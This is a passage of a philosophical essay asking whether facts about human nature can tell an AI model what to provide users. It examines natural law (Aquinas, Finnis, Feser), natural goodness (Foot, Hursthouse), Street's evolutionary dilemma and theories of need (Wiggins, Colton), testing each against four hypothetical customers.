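In words, *a* must be able to rationally believe (◇ₐ) that it is physically possible (P) for everyone to treat *C* as justifying *A* while *a*'s own reasons still hold and *a* acts on them. Someone who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it fails this test. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would add security and he could not get away with it. Whether shops would do this is a factual question that researchers could put to shopkeepers. An ambulance driver who uses the siren on every trip also fails if motorists would then stop giving way.

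Under another of their principles, an agent must choose, from the actions the other principles allow, the one it can rationally expect to produce the most utility, such as happiness. Pulling out into moving traffic without waiting for a gap is dangerous where other drivers don't expect it, but can be acceptable where they make room. A survey of local driving habits can therefore change what a driverless car should do without changing the principle.

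This division of labour seems right, and it still allows facts about human nature to matter a good deal. But the principles need a separate defence. The test that the thief fails depends on how he describes his reasons, and a thief with peculiar enough reasons might pass, since shops would not change their security for him. The principles also mostly rule things out. Only the one about utility gives much guidance on what an assistant should provide, and its goal is happiness, so facts about human nature would be useful just as information about how to make people happy.

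### Four possible bridges

A defender of the bridge premise therefore needs a connection between human nature and reasons that does not also give people a reason to take revenge. There are four main candidates.

Perhaps "good" just means fulfilling one's nature. We call a watch bad if it keeps poor time, because keeping time is what watches are for. If people have something like a function too, the teenager should sleep because teenagers are growing into adults, and the widower should see his neighbours because sociability is part of a complete human life. The nun is a harder case. Either she is failing to fulfil her nature, or she is fulfilling a higher part of it, and then we need a way to rank the parts. It is also unclear whether the autistic adult should live up to the nature of the species or to her own. Watchmakers decide what watches are for. Evolutionary biology has no equivalent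 of the watchmaker for people, though natural-law theorists try to provide one.

Another possibility is that human nature shows what harms people. This view handles the four customers best. Lack of sleep harms teenagers, so the assistant has a reason to protect the teenager's sleep, and nothing suggests that celibacy is harming the nun. For the widower and the autistic adult, the answer depends, as it should, on whether being alone is harming *them*. But the assistant's reason to act is now the harm rather than human nature. Lead poisoning would matter just as much if it had nothing to do with human nature, and the assistant has no reason to satisfy a natural craving that does no good. We also have to say what counts as harm, which theories of need try to do.

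Or the test might be what people endorse when they reflect on their own nature. Most of us would keep friendship and give up at least some of our taste for revenge. The nun has presumably thought about celibacy more than most people, and the autistic adult can defend the way she arranges her week. This test also allows some intervention. Kim and colleagues describe a man who means to cross the road if no cars are coming and steps out in front of one he has not noticed. Pulling him back does not conflict with his plan. A reminder might help the widower in the same way if he means to keep his friends and has lost track of how long it is since he saw them. The problem is that which parts of human nature count now depends on reflection. This is the idealised-preference view again, applied to human nature, and the assistant may have influenced the widower's reflections.

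The last candidate is for the company simply to decide to build an assistant that provides what human nature calls for, without claiming that doing so is good. Proposals from evolutionary psychology usually avoid Hume's objection this way. For example, "If you want to meet people's evolved needs, provide companionship" is a factual claim about means and ends that researchers can test.

This is legitimate, but it gives the company no reason to choose this specification over another. A rival could order an assistant that maximises the hours people spend with it, and "if you want them to stay, flatter them" is a factual claim too. The brief also doesn't help the company answer the nun, who can reasonably ask why a product in her home should follow a plan that includes a husband. "That is what we decided to build" is true but doesn't answer her question, and a real answer would have to appeal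 to harm, to what she would endorse, or to some other value. The brief doesn't settle the choice between the teenager's sweets and sleep either.

### If evolution explains our values

Each of these bridges relies at some point on people's judgements about what is good or harmful. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) argues that evolution's role in forming those judgements should worry realists about value, even though it may seem reassuring that the judgements would then be part of human nature too. Realists hold that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes, including those we would have on reflection.

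Street begins with the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what we value. People almost everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, favour their children, return favours and punish those who harm them. We would expect these attitudes in creatures whose ancestors left many descendants. She thinks selection influenced our considered judgements indirectly, by acting on simpler tendencies that we share with other animals, such as a chimpanzee's inclination to help those who have groomed it. Our considered judgements grew out of these tendencies. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel called on to kill another man's children, and our considered morality would probably look very different.

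A realist must then say how natural selection is related to the truth about value. If there is no relation, our value judgements could be true only by luck. Reflection would not fix this, because we can only test some of our value judgements against others, and all of them have the same history. Street compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools.

The realist can reply that selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truth about value, as it favoured those who noticed predators. Street answers that ancestors who thought they should care for their children did so and left more descendants, whether or not the thought was true. She argues that this explanation is better. It is simpler because it does not assume independent truths about value, and it also explains why people so readily treat outsiders worse than their own group, which selection could favour even though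 many of us now think it is wrong.

She thinks that value depends on our attitudes and on how well they survive scrutiny in light of one another, so evolution could have shaped the attitudes we start with without making our values mistaken. She also admits that her evolutionary claims are partly speculative. Still, her argument is a problem for anyone who hopes to discover that goodness is identical to some part of human nature, as water is to H₂O. To decide which part, we would have to rely on the judgements whose reliability is in question.

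Realists have replied in several ways. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts all fail. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that one side of the dilemma is harmless if a particular claim about value is true and the other is harmless if it is false, so Street adds nothing to the doubts that realists already faced. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out another common response, that the argument proves too much. If it defeats realism about reasons for action, it also defeats realism about reasons for *belief*, and it is hard to accept that what the evidence supports depends on our attitudes. Street accepts that her argument probably extends that far. Graber (2012), in *Medusa's Gaze Reflected*, turns the dilemma against antirealists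 like her.

David Enoch, whose watch example raised trouble for idealised preferences, replies that our value judgements can be roughly right even though selection did not favour them for being true. Selection pushed our ancestors towards valuing survival, and survival is usually good. This reply may well rescue realism, but it assumes that survival is good, which Enoch does not get from evolution. It therefore cannot help someone who wants to show that a thing is good *because* it is part of our evolved nature, a standard that would also make revenge good, since selection favoured that too.

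## Natural law and natural goodness

Enoch had to assume that survival is good. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas would have called this a safe assumption, because he thought that anyone who can reason about what to do already recognises life as worth preserving. Aquinas is the central figure in natural-law ethics, the tradition that bases morality on what human beings are and holds that everyone can learn its main principles by reasoning. Writers disagree about which other theories belong to the tradition, but *The Natural Law Tradition in Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that his belongs if any theory does. A newer group of philosophers, drawing on Aristotle, defends what they call natural goodness, the view that we judge people good or bad much as we judge an oak or a wolf to be a good example of its kind. Both groups openly use "human nature"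 to mean a standard for living.

### Aquinas's precepts

In *The Natural Law*, one of the questions that make up his *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas compares reasoning about action with reasoning about what is true. Nobody can prove that a statement and its denial are never both true, since any proof would rely on it. He thinks that reasoning about action has a similar starting point, which is that we should pursue what is good and avoid what is evil. Nobody could learn from this precept alone which things are good. Aquinas therefore looks at what people are naturally inclined towards, and holds that reason recognises those things as goods. He arranges them in three levels:

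- *What people share with everything that exists.* Every substance tends to keep itself in being, so whatever preserves human life belongs to the natural law.
- *What people share with other animals.* This includes sex between male and female and the raising of offspring.
- *What belongs to people as rational beings.* They are inclined to know the truth about God and to live in society, so they should avoid ignorance and avoid offending the people they live with.

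An assistant that followed this list would have reason to protect the teenager's sleep and to encourage the widower to see his neighbours. But people are also inclined to eat sugar and take revenge. Aquinas replies that desires like these belong to the natural law only insofar as reason governs them.

Aquinas thinks that reason is what makes us human, so he would deny that human nature drops out when reason becomes the standard, which is how the bridge premise was supposed to fail. Everything tends to act according to its form, as fire tends to give off heat, and the human form is a rational soul. Acting reasonably is therefore natural to people, and every sin is in one sense against nature. This rescues the bridge premise, but designers could no longer learn what is natural by watching people, because they would have to know which inclinations are reasonable.

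Aquinas's view of natural law permits the nun's celibacy. Elsewhere in the *Summa* he considers the objection that lifelong virginity breaks a precept of nature. He answers that each person has to eat, but the duty to have children falls on humankind as a whole, which fulfils it if enough people have them. He compares this to an army in which some soldiers guard the camp while others carry the standards or fight. An assistant that follows Aquinas therefore need not try to change the nun's mind.

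Aquinas also holds that the most general principles of natural law apply to everyone, but that rules have more exceptions as they become more particular. We should usually return what someone has left with us for safekeeping, but not if he wants it back to attack our country. Adding conditions to the rule doesn't help, because each one is another way for it to fail. People can also be mistaken about what the natural law requires. Aquinas cites Julius Caesar's report that the Germans once saw nothing wrong with banditry, and he blames such errors on passion, bad habits or a bad natural condition. That explanation may be right about the Germans, but it is hard to rely on in a current dispute because each side can say it about the other.

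### Do we infer the goods or just see them?

On the traditional reading of Aquinas, we first establish what human beings are and then work out what is good for them. For example, people are rational animals, knowledge completes a rational animal, and so knowledge is good for people. Hume's objection would defeat this inference if "rational animal" were a neutral description. Defenders of the traditional reading say it isn't, because natures are directed at ends. They would say that nobody fully understands what a heart is without understanding that it is for pumping blood.

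In the 1960s the Catholic philosopher Germain Grisez proposed a different reading of Aquinas. His commentary *The First Principle of Practical Reason* argues that Aquinas has many self-evident principles, including one for each basic human good, and does not derive the specific precepts of natural law from the precept to pursue good. This reading became the "new natural law" theory, best known from *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980) by the legal philosopher John Finnis.

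Finnis lists seven basic goods: life (including health), knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, friendship, practical reasonableness (using one's intelligence to decide how to live) and "religion". He puts "religion" in quotation marks because an atheist who thinks hard about whether the universe has any ultimate order is also pursuing that good. *Does Finnis Get Natural Rights for Everyone* explains that the goods are self-evident, meaning that people can see their value on deep reflection, even if not at first, and that none is more fundamental than the others. According to *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2020), the goods are the starting points for all deliberation, and morality consists in choosing reasonably among the options they open up.

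Finnis denies that he infers any of this from facts about human nature. He accepts Hume's point about logic and thinks we learn about the goods in another way. Suppose a child wonders why the moon changes shape. Her curiosity is a psychological fact and proves nothing about value. But as she follows it up, she comes to see that finding things out is worth doing, for other people as well as for her. Finnis thinks her curiosity prompts this act of understanding but is not a premise from which she deduces it.

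Finnis has an argument that knowledge, at least, is more than a matter of taste. Someone who seriously asserts that knowledge is not worth having presumably thinks that this is true and worth knowing, so his assertion undermines what he asserts. The argument is clever, though the sceptic might only want to provoke, and not think his claim worth knowing. It also doesn't extend to the other goods on Finnis's list, which could look like a report of his tastes. Someone can deny that play is good, for example, without undermining his own claim.

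Facts about human nature still matter to Finnis, who agrees that different goods would suit a different kind of creature. But he thinks we must first understand what is worth aiming at in order to find out what human nature is. He draws this conclusion from Aquinas, who held that we know a thing's nature through its capacities, its capacities through its activities, and its activities through what they aim at. On his reading, Aquinas argues from "reasonable" to "natural" and never the other way round.

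Oderberg (2020), in *The Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Law*, complains that the new theory relies so little on metaphysics. He calls it "agent-centered" because it looks for the goods in people's reasons for acting, and he prefers a "world-centered" approach. His complaint has some force when people disagree, since a theorist who starts from self-evident goods has little to offer someone who doesn't find them self-evident. Mark Murphy has suggested a compromise: perhaps a single fact makes it true both that friendship completes a human life and that we have reason to pursue friendship, although we can know either without inferring it from the other, much as with water and H₂O. This may be the best version of the bridge premise that natural lawyers have, but it doesn't provide a method for finding new goods in facts about human nature.

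A company that adopted Finnis's view would therefore start with his list of basic goods and use research on human beings to find out how to promote them. Some of the results are attractive. Finnis thinks that the basic goods have no common scale, so the nun can give up marriage for religion without making a mistake, provided she doesn't treat marriage as worthless. Pleasure is not on the list, so the theory clearly favors the teenager's sleep over the sweets, though it may give pleasure too little weight. The theory gives less guidance about the widower, who can say that he spends his evenings with the assistant on knowledge and play. Finnis could reply that the widower is neglecting friendship, but the theory allows people to neglect some goods for the sake of others.

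### Contraception as a test

Contraception is a good test of whether natural law can produce a detailed rule, because natural lawyers have tried so hard to get one. Faith's *Sexual Morality* describes how Catholic manuals of moral theology used to look for God's design in the physical facts about sex. Their main argument against contraception, which philosophers call the perverted faculty argument, runs roughly as follows:

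1. The sexual faculty exists for the sake of procreation.
2. It is wrong to use a faculty while acting against the end for which it exists.
3. People who use contraception during sex do this.
4. So contraception is wrong.

Most critics attack the claim that acting against a faculty's end is wrong. They point out that nobody objects to chewing sugarless gum, walking on one's hands or wearing earplugs. In *Neo Scholastic Essays*, Feser replies that walking on one's hands uses them for something *other* than their usual end, and wearing earplugs means not using one's hearing, but neither uses a faculty *contrary* to its end. A closer parallel would be eating a large meal and then vomiting in order to eat another, which many people do find disturbing.

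This deals with most of the counterexamples but doesn't explain why contrary use is wrong. Feser argues that a thing's nature sets its ends and that what is good for it is what fulfills them, so frustrating such an end can't be good for the person. But people have many ends. Suppose a couple have four children and could not feed a fifth. Contraception frustrates one end of one faculty, but it may help them do almost everything else that natural lawyers say parents should do. To condemn it, we would have to treat the end of an organ as binding on its owner every time she uses it, and the biology doesn't support that claim.

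The older manuals also relied on God's intentions for support. Henry Davis, who wrote one of them, referred to what "Nature, i.e. God, intended", and the sixteenth-century theologian Francisco Suárez had taught that God's will makes it obligatory to follow the design. This may convince a believer, but it makes the rule depend on a designer's intentions, so an engineer who wants a standard based on human nature alone cannot use it.

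Feser notes that the new natural lawyers dislike the perverted faculty argument as much as secular critics do. Grisez complained that it had exposed Catholic moral thought to "endless ridicule", and Finnis also called it ridiculous. Yet both think contraception is wrong. Grisez argued that couples who use it act against the basic good of life by trying to prevent a new life from beginning. An obvious objection is that the Catholic Church allows couples to avoid pregnancy by having sex only on infertile days. Grisez replied that declining to bring about a good is different from acting against it. The distinction is real but thin when a couple using contraception and a couple relying on infertile days both want no more children and plan accordingly.

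Other people in the same tradition reach the opposite conclusion. In 1966 most members of a commission advising Pope Paul VI favoured permitting contraception, but he upheld the ban two years later. *Natural law, Aquinas and the Magisterium* (2024) argues that natural-law theories from before the Middle Ages lend no authority to the Church's teaching on sex. Defenders can fairly reply that a conclusion may be true even if some arguments for it are bad. But people who have studied natural law all their lives disagree about contraception, and even those who reach the same conclusion disagree about the reasons, so a company can't expect its assistant to find the answer in human nature.

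Aquinas's remarks on sex also show how the factual side of the argument can go wrong. He calls sex between men contrary to nature in a special sense, because the union of male and female is natural to all animals. Zoologists have since recorded sexual behaviour between males in many species. This doesn't vindicate gay men, however, because the behaviour of other species, which includes eating their young, was never good evidence of what is right for humans.

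### Wolves, oaks and people

Defenders of natural goodness also start with animals, but they don't ask people to copy them. They study the logic of sentences like "the wolf hunts in packs", which the philosopher Michael Thompson analysed in the 1990s and later in *Life and Action* (2008). That sentence is true even though some wolves hunt alone. A sentence of this kind can even be true when most members of the species are exceptions. For example, the mayfly breeds shortly before it dies, although most mayflies die before they can breed.

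These life-form judgements also combine differently from statistics. If most members of a species have one trait and most have another, it doesn't follow that most have both. If 60% have each trait, as few as 20% may have both. But if the wolf hunts in packs and the wolf suckles its young, it follows that the wolf does both. Thompson thinks that such judgements together describe a form of life, and that we need them even to say what is going on in front of us. For example, a bacterium that divides in two is reproducing, but when a skin cell divides in a similar way, a person is growing or healing.

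Life-form judgements support an unusual kind of inference:

1. The wolf hunts in packs.
2. This wolf does not.
3. So this wolf is defective in that respect.

Philippa Foot built an ethical theory on this inference in *Natural Goodness* (2001). She first restricts it to traits that matter to the organism's life. A blue tit without the usual blue patch on its head may be none the worse for it, but an owl that cannot see in the dark is worse off. In plants and animals, the traits that matter are those that serve survival and reproduction. An oak needs deep roots because it is tall and heavy and can't move out of the wind, so an oak with shallow roots is a poor one. Wolves live by hunting together, so a wolf that eats with the pack but doesn't hunt with it is also defective.

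Foot thinks we judge people in the same way. Human beings depend on getting each other to do things, and they can't always use force or affection, so they need to be able to rely on promises. Someone who breaks them without good reason is therefore defective as a human being. One of her examples is the explorer Nicholas Miklouho-Maclay, who had promised a servant never to photograph him. Once, when the servant was asleep in front of him, Miklouho-Maclay could have taken the picture without anyone knowing or coming to harm, but he kept his word. Foot thinks he was right to, because people couldn't rely on promises that lapsed whenever nobody was looking.

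She thinks that what is good for human beings goes beyond what is good for plants and animals, so people need not live only to survive and reproduce. In her view, an inability to have children is a defect, but choosing celibacy need not be. This seems right about the nun, but it also means that we cannot learn what human good includes by comparing people with oaks and wolves.

Rosalind Hursthouse fills in more of the detail in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). She thinks that we evaluate a social animal by how well its parts, reactions, actions and emotions serve four ends:

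- its own survival
- the continuance of its species
- its characteristic enjoyments and freedom from pain
- the good functioning of its group

Only the ends of survival and reproduction apply to plants. The ends can conflict, as when a bee dies after stinging to defend the hive. We can also use these ends to test human character. Honesty and kindness help groups to function, and parents' love for their children helps the species to continue. But Hursthouse adds that people differ from other animals because their characteristic way of living is a *rational* one. By this she means any way of living that they can rightly see as good and as something they have reason to do.

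That addition makes the theory more believable, since it lets people reject what their ancestors did. But it also seems to make the theory rely mostly on ethical judgments we have already made. If we must already know what people can *rightly* see as good, the four ends are at most a checklist. Hursthouse largely accepts this. She doesn't expect to convince a wicked person with neutral facts, and she describes the theory as a way of examining ethical beliefs a few at a time, from within an ethical outlook. The four ends can still help with that, for example by reminding a designer who had thought only about customers' enjoyment that health and community matter too.

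### Objections to natural goodness

The inference from "the wolf" to "this wolf" is meant to be about what benefits living things, but natural selection ultimately favours the spread of genes, whether or not the organism benefits. Many biologists and philosophers take a trait's function to be the effect for which selection favoured it. The male antechinus, a mouse-sized Australian marsupial, puts so much into its first breeding season that the stress kills it. Nothing is wrong with such a male by the standard of selection, but it is hard to say that his hormones are good for him. If human jealousy or aggression evolved in the same way, someone whose jealousy or aggression worked perfectly might be miserable and make everyone else miserable too.

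Foot replies that she does not mean "function" in the evolutionary sense. She is asking what part a trait plays in the organism's life now, which people could answer about owls long before Darwin. The objection therefore doesn't refute her, but she also can't use evolutionary biology to support her view. Someone also has to decide what counts as the organism's life going well. This is fairly easy for an owl, because nearly everything it does contributes to feeding, safety or breeding. It is harder for people, who also do things like write symphonies and enter convents, and who disagree about whether these are worth doing.

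Free-riders raise a different problem. Foot's lazy wolf looks defective because we imagine it as a failed hunter, but selection can maintain cheats as a regular part of a species. Among bluegill sunfish, some males build nests and guard the eggs, while others dart in and fertilise eggs that a nest-builder will then look after. Biologists have a simple model of how two such types can coexist. Suppose two animals compete for food worth *V*. "Doves" share it with each other and give way to "hawks". Hawks always fight for it, and the loser suffers an injury that costs *C*, which is more than *V*. If a fraction *p* of the population are hawks, the average payoffs are:

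hawk: *p*(*V* − *C*)/2 + (1 − *p*)*V*

dove: (1 − *p*)*V*/2

Hawks and doves have equal payoffs when the share of hawks, *p*, is *V*/*C*. If the food adds 2 to an animal's fitness (*V*) and an injury subtracts 10 (*C*), selection will tend to keep about a fifth of the population as hawks, and neither type is a defective version of the other.

Thompson's account can handle the sunfish, because "the bluegill has two kinds of male" is a valid life-form judgement. But then the males that cheat are not defective, and we would have to say the same of charming liars if they had always been a minority that benefited from everyone else's honesty. Foot and Hursthouse can rightly answer that such people harm the groups they live in, but the cheating sunfish also harm the males that build nests. To call the liars defective, we have to favour the form of life in which people trust each other, and the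 reason to favour it seems to be that it is better, not that it is natural.

John McDowell raised what may be the deepest objection in *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995), an essay he wrote in Foot's honour. He imagines a wolf that acquires the ability to reason. It knows that wolves need to hunt together, but it can step back from its impulse to join the hunt and ask why it should, when it could doze while the others hunt and then take a share of the meat. Repeating that wolves hunt in packs won't help, because the wolf already accepts that and wants to know why it should matter to its own choice. People can ask the same question about any fact about what human beings need or typically do.

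For McDowell, there is still reason to be good. He thinks a decent upbringing gives people a "second nature" that lets them see, for instance, that someone's distress is a reason to help, and that they need no further proof from the nature they were born with. Foot instead questions the wolf's assumption that it already knows what is rational and can judge being a good wolf by that standard. For human beings, she argues, choosing well is part of being good, so morality has no separate standard of rationality to meet. Once someone agrees that all the reasons favour keeping a promise, there is no further reason to give him if he asks why he should act on them.

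Foot's reply is a good answer to someone who wants a selfish reason to be moral, but it doesn't help someone who is trying to find out what the reasons are. The autistic adult can ask why she should have visitors just because human beings are sociable animals, without looking for an excuse to behave badly. She wants to know what good the visitors would do her. A useful answer would have to mention something about her life. If there is nothing to mention, the claim that human beings are sociable gives her no reason to have visitors.

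### Natural law as a target for AI

A few writers have proposed building AI on this tradition. Hou and Green (2023), in *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment*, suggest five values that humanity needs to go on existing: survival, sustainable existence across generations, society, education and truth. They find all five in Aquinas's passage about natural inclinations. Survival matches the inclination people share with everything else. Sustainable existence and education match the inclination to have and educate children, which people share with animals. Society and truth match the inclinations that belong to rational beings. Hou and Green consider Aquinas out of date on many issues but think he identified something significant about the core of human nature.

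Their main argument does not depend on him. It tries to show that rejecting any of the five values is absurd:

1. Suppose that people valued the opposite of one of these, such as isolation or falsehood.
2. If they acted on this, humanity would die out.
3. Humans are the only beings known to make moral evaluations, so valuing would then end.
4. So these people would value there being no valuing, which is a contradiction.

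The view that humanity should peacefully die out is grim but consistent. Someone who holds it hopes that valuing will one day end, much as the founder of a charity may hope that it will close because nobody needs it. Hou and Green would do better to say that almost everybody wants humanity to continue, and that nearly everything else people care about depends on it. That would justify the five values to nearly everyone, without claiming to refute those who disagree.

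Even then, the argument supports much less than Hou and Green recommend. They say the conditions apply to groups, so not everyone has to reproduce or live in society all the time. This allows for the nun, for the reason Aquinas gave. But they also want AI to help people form relationships with each other and not to replace those relationships, and humanity will not go extinct if one widower prefers his assistant to his neighbours. To reach their recommendation, they have to read "society" as a condition for living *well*. They allow this reading, but their argument about extinction then doesn't support the recommendation.

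Hou and Green acknowledge that developers would have to turn the five values into intermediate principles and then into rules for particular situations, and that different societies would interpret the values differently. They leave open whether a system can be aligned with people whose interpretations conflict. Their scheme may be most useful as a check on other targets. They classify the published principles of five technology companies under the five values and find that none mentions education and only two mention the long term. They also use the values to define "harmless" more precisely, as not threatening survival, society or any of the other values.

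The LessWrong user hagen b goes further in a series that draws on Aquinas. The series starts from the familiar problems with preferences and concludes that alignment needs a standard not set by anyone's preference or decree. A triangle ought to have three sides because of what a triangle is, and a heart that fails to pump blood is defective whatever anyone thinks of it. In the same way, hagen b argues, health, social bonds, meaningful work, self-direction and learning are good for people because of what people are, and the sciences can investigate these goods. On this view, Gabriel's thief is not a counterexample, because stealing is against the thief's own good, properly understood.

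The new claim here is about how an AI should use this knowledge. Hagen b argues that designers should orient the system towards understanding what is true, including about human good. It argues against writing down a list of human goods and training a system to maximise it, because the goods are plural, people dispute their ranking, and a system could game the specification. The difference is supposed to be like that between a pupil who follows a rule because the teacher said so and one who follows it because she sees the point.

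Developers who find this picture of a wise assistant appealing still have to train one, and to tell whether training is working they need to recognise good judgement. They would still rely on somebody's view of human good, if only to grade the system's answers. Understanding does not remove conflicts between goods either. The widower's social bonds and his self-direction are both on hagen b's list, and they favour different answers. The analogy with the heart is also weaker than it looks, because doctors agree about what hearts do, whereas people who accept that human good is objective and that reason can discover it have disagreed about contraception for decades.

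The most worrying part is the account of manipulation. For hagen b, an adviser who changes what someone wants is giving counsel if the aim is to help the person reason more clearly about what is good, and manipulating if the aim is to mislead. A parent who talks a child out of taking drugs is giving counsel. But an assistant that was sincerely wrong about the good could press the nun to leave her convent and count this as counsel. The distinction needs an additional limit on *how* the assistant may influence people, even when it is sure that it is right.

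Pope Leo XIV raised a related worry in his first encyclical, a formal letter of Church teaching, which came out in May 2026. Catholic World Report's *Full Text of Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) describes it as developing Catholic social teaching on dignity, work and the common good in light of artificial intelligence. Leo argues that aligning AI with a morality is not enough if a few people decide what the morality is. His point applies to natural law as much as to any other target. Even if there is an objective standard, that doesn't make it fair for a few engineers to enforce their reading of it. Somebody at the company would still have to choose between Feser's version of natural law and Finnis's, or between either of them and Foot's account, and millions of customers would live with the choice.

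Leo also argues that people often flourish through their limits. If so, an assistant that removes every difficulty from someone's life may harm them. The idea fits the nun, whose vow is a limit she has built her life around, and it may fit the widower. His neighbours are sometimes busy or dull, and they expect things from him in return, while the assistant is always available and expects nothing. Learning to put up with the neighbours could be part of what he would gain from them. But the idea doesn't apply to every limit, since nobody thinks he should refuse a replacement for a bad hip.

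## Needs as distinct from wants

The widower should have his new hip because he needs it. Most people would accept this explanation without asking about the natural purpose of hips, so needs look like an attractive target for AI. A defender of needs only has to show that there are things people can't do without, while natural law theorists have to show that human beings have proper ends.

The word "need" also seems to link facts to reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, John has a migraine and needs a painkiller. Whether he needs one looks like a question of fact, but once we know he does, we have a reason to give him one. Wants differ from needs, since people often want things they don't need and can be wrong about what they need. Pölzler (2021), in *Basic needs in normative contexts*, mentions a diabetic who thinks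 she needs sugar when she needs insulin. An assistant might persuade her to want sugar without changing what she needs.

Needing something does not logically entail having a reason to get it. *On human needs and moral appraisals* (1963) points out that someone can say "he needs it but he ought not to have it" without contradicting himself. A need is a good reason that other reasons may outweigh, which is all the bridge premise requires.

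Some needs give us no reason to meet them. An arsonist needs a match, but nobody has a reason to hand him one. His need is *instrumental*, since it depends on a particular aim and matters only if the aim does. A person has a *categorical* need for something if she must have it to avoid serious harm, whatever her aims. Pölzler observes that someone on hunger strike still needs food, although she isn't trying to eat. Only categorical needs can support the bridge premise.

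A standing need is also different from an unmet one. Everyone has a standing need for sleep, but someone who has just slept well doesn't need to be offered a bed. Humans being a social species could therefore show, at most, that the autistic adult has a standing need for company. If she sees a friend every Sunday, she may already have met it.

### Is every need for some further end?

The political philosopher Brian Barry argued in 1965 that "need" adds nothing of its own. "Mary needs a hat" is incomplete until we know what the hat is for, such as avoiding sunburn. Barry thought that every claim of need has the form "A needs X in order to Y", and that the only interesting question is whether Y is worth having. If he is right, a company that tells its assistant to meet people's needs must still decide which ends the assistant should serve.

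The philosopher David Wiggins replied that "need" has another sense, in which people need what they must have to avoid harm. If I tell you that the baby needs a clean nappy, it would be strange to ask what for, because avoiding harm is already part of what "needs" means here.

Others doubt that "need" has two senses. Brandon, in *The Philosophy of Need*, suggests that when a speaker doesn't say what something is needed for, listeners assume it is for survival or avoiding harm, because they can guess this without knowing anything about the particular person. Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, argues that "need" works like "must". "Hillary needs water" and "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" both describe what has to be true for some standard to be met, and only the standard differs. Fletcher concludes that if needs matter because harm matters, need cannot be the most basic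 idea in morality.

Barry's side seems to have the better account of the word, but the diabetic has just as strong a claim to her insulin on either view. Designers still have to decide what counts as harm, because the word "need" doesn't settle it. Brandon therefore recommends always stating what a need is for. He worries that officials can otherwise reduce almost any need to bare survival by asking "do you really need that?", as King Lear's daughters do when they take away his hundred knights. For example, "the widower needs company" could mean that he needs it to stay well or to live a complete human life. A doctor could help to check the first claim, but the second depends on a view like Foot's or Finnis's.

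### Wiggins's definition and Colton's alternative

Wiggins thought it unjust to sacrifice one person's vital needs to the mere desires of a larger number, so he had to distinguish needs from wants and define a need precisely. In Reader's *A Philosophy of Need*, he recalls the planning of London's ring roads in the 1960s, when the total of many small time savings for drivers outweighed the loss of other people's homes. An AI system that added up preferences could make the same trade.

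*To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) defines a need in terms of possible futures. Suppose we want to know whether the teenager needs to sleep this week.

1. Start with the world as it is now, including its history and the laws of nature.
2. Consider the ways things could go from here. Leave out futures that are not economically, technologically or politically realistic, and those that depend on someone acting unacceptably.
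3. Choose a later time, such as next month, and keep only the futures in which she is unharmed at that time.
4. If she sleeps this week in all of those futures, and there is at least one of them, then she needs to sleep this week.

Human nature matters at step 2, because the human body rules out any realistic future in which the teenager stays awake all week and is well. Wiggins calls a need *basic* if it results from a law of nature, an unalterable fact about the environment or a fact about the human constitution. He calls it *vital* if going without would be seriously bad, the need is hard to change and hardly anything else would do instead. Human nature is therefore one of several sources of needs. People also need money for shoes under this definition of need, because it excludes futures in which they steal the shoes. Step 3 also requires a standard of harm, which Wiggins never states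 exactly.

Colton argues that the definition gives the wrong results in several cases. If you wake up in the desert at sunset in a T-shirt, you could survive with a campfire, warm clothes or a dune buggy, so by the definition you need none of them in particular. The definition also creates needs that nobody has. If skipping the dentist is the only way to be free of pain tomorrow, it implies that you need to skip the dentist. It also implies that you don't need to keep away from a bomb with a 70% chance of going off, because you might stand beside it and come to no harm.

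Colton replaces the survey of futures with a comparison between having a thing and lacking it. You need it if both of these are true:

- without it, your life would be unsatisfactory for some period, and worse in that period than it would have been with it
- without it, your life from now on would be worse in total

The campfire now counts as a need, but skipping the dentist does not, because it would make your life worse overall. For dangers that may not happen, Colton compares expected values, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose the bomb has a 70% chance of exploding, and your day is worth −90 if it explodes beside you and 10 otherwise. Standing beside it gives an expected value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−90) = −60, while keeping away gives 10, so you need to keep away.

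An assistant could use this test more easily than Wiggins's, because it compares two ways that one person's life might go. But human nature is no longer part of the definition. Facts about the species are only evidence of what would happen to someone with or without the thing in question.

The test also makes needs very common. Colton suggests that a life is satisfactory only when it is going *well*, so someone with a bad headache needs a painkiller. Fletcher's example of Felipe gives a good reason not to set the level much lower. Felipe is flourishing when he falls ill. Without a transplant he would live with pain and give up many of his projects, and he surely needs the transplant even though his life would stay above any bare minimum without it. But if needs are this common, they can't always come before luxuries. Colton accepts this, and suggests that a god who could turn one person's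 good year into a blissful one perhaps should do so, even if a stranger's migraine then lasted five minutes longer.

### What people need

An assistant cannot learn from any of this which things to provide. Philosophers who have tried to answer that question disagree about what makes going without something a harm, so their answers depend on human nature to different degrees.

Harry Frankfurt gave special weight only to needs that people can't help having. These include needs that come from a desire the person can't get rid of, as with an addiction, and needs that have nothing to do with desire, as when a sick person needs medicine. A need that exists only because of a desire the person could give up has no special weight. On this view, human nature matters because it is one source of things we can't help, but addiction is another, so even the teenager's craving for sweets could count as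 a need if she can't shake it off.

David Braybrooke started from social life, asking what people must have to act as parents, householders, workers and citizens. His list includes food, rest, education, recreation, companionship, social acceptance, freedom from harassment and sexual activity. The last item may seem to imply that a nun lacks something she needs, but Braybrooke cares partly about whether people have a genuine choice to take on these roles, and she could have chosen to be a parent. Biology explains why a worker must eat, but not why these four roles are the ones that matter.

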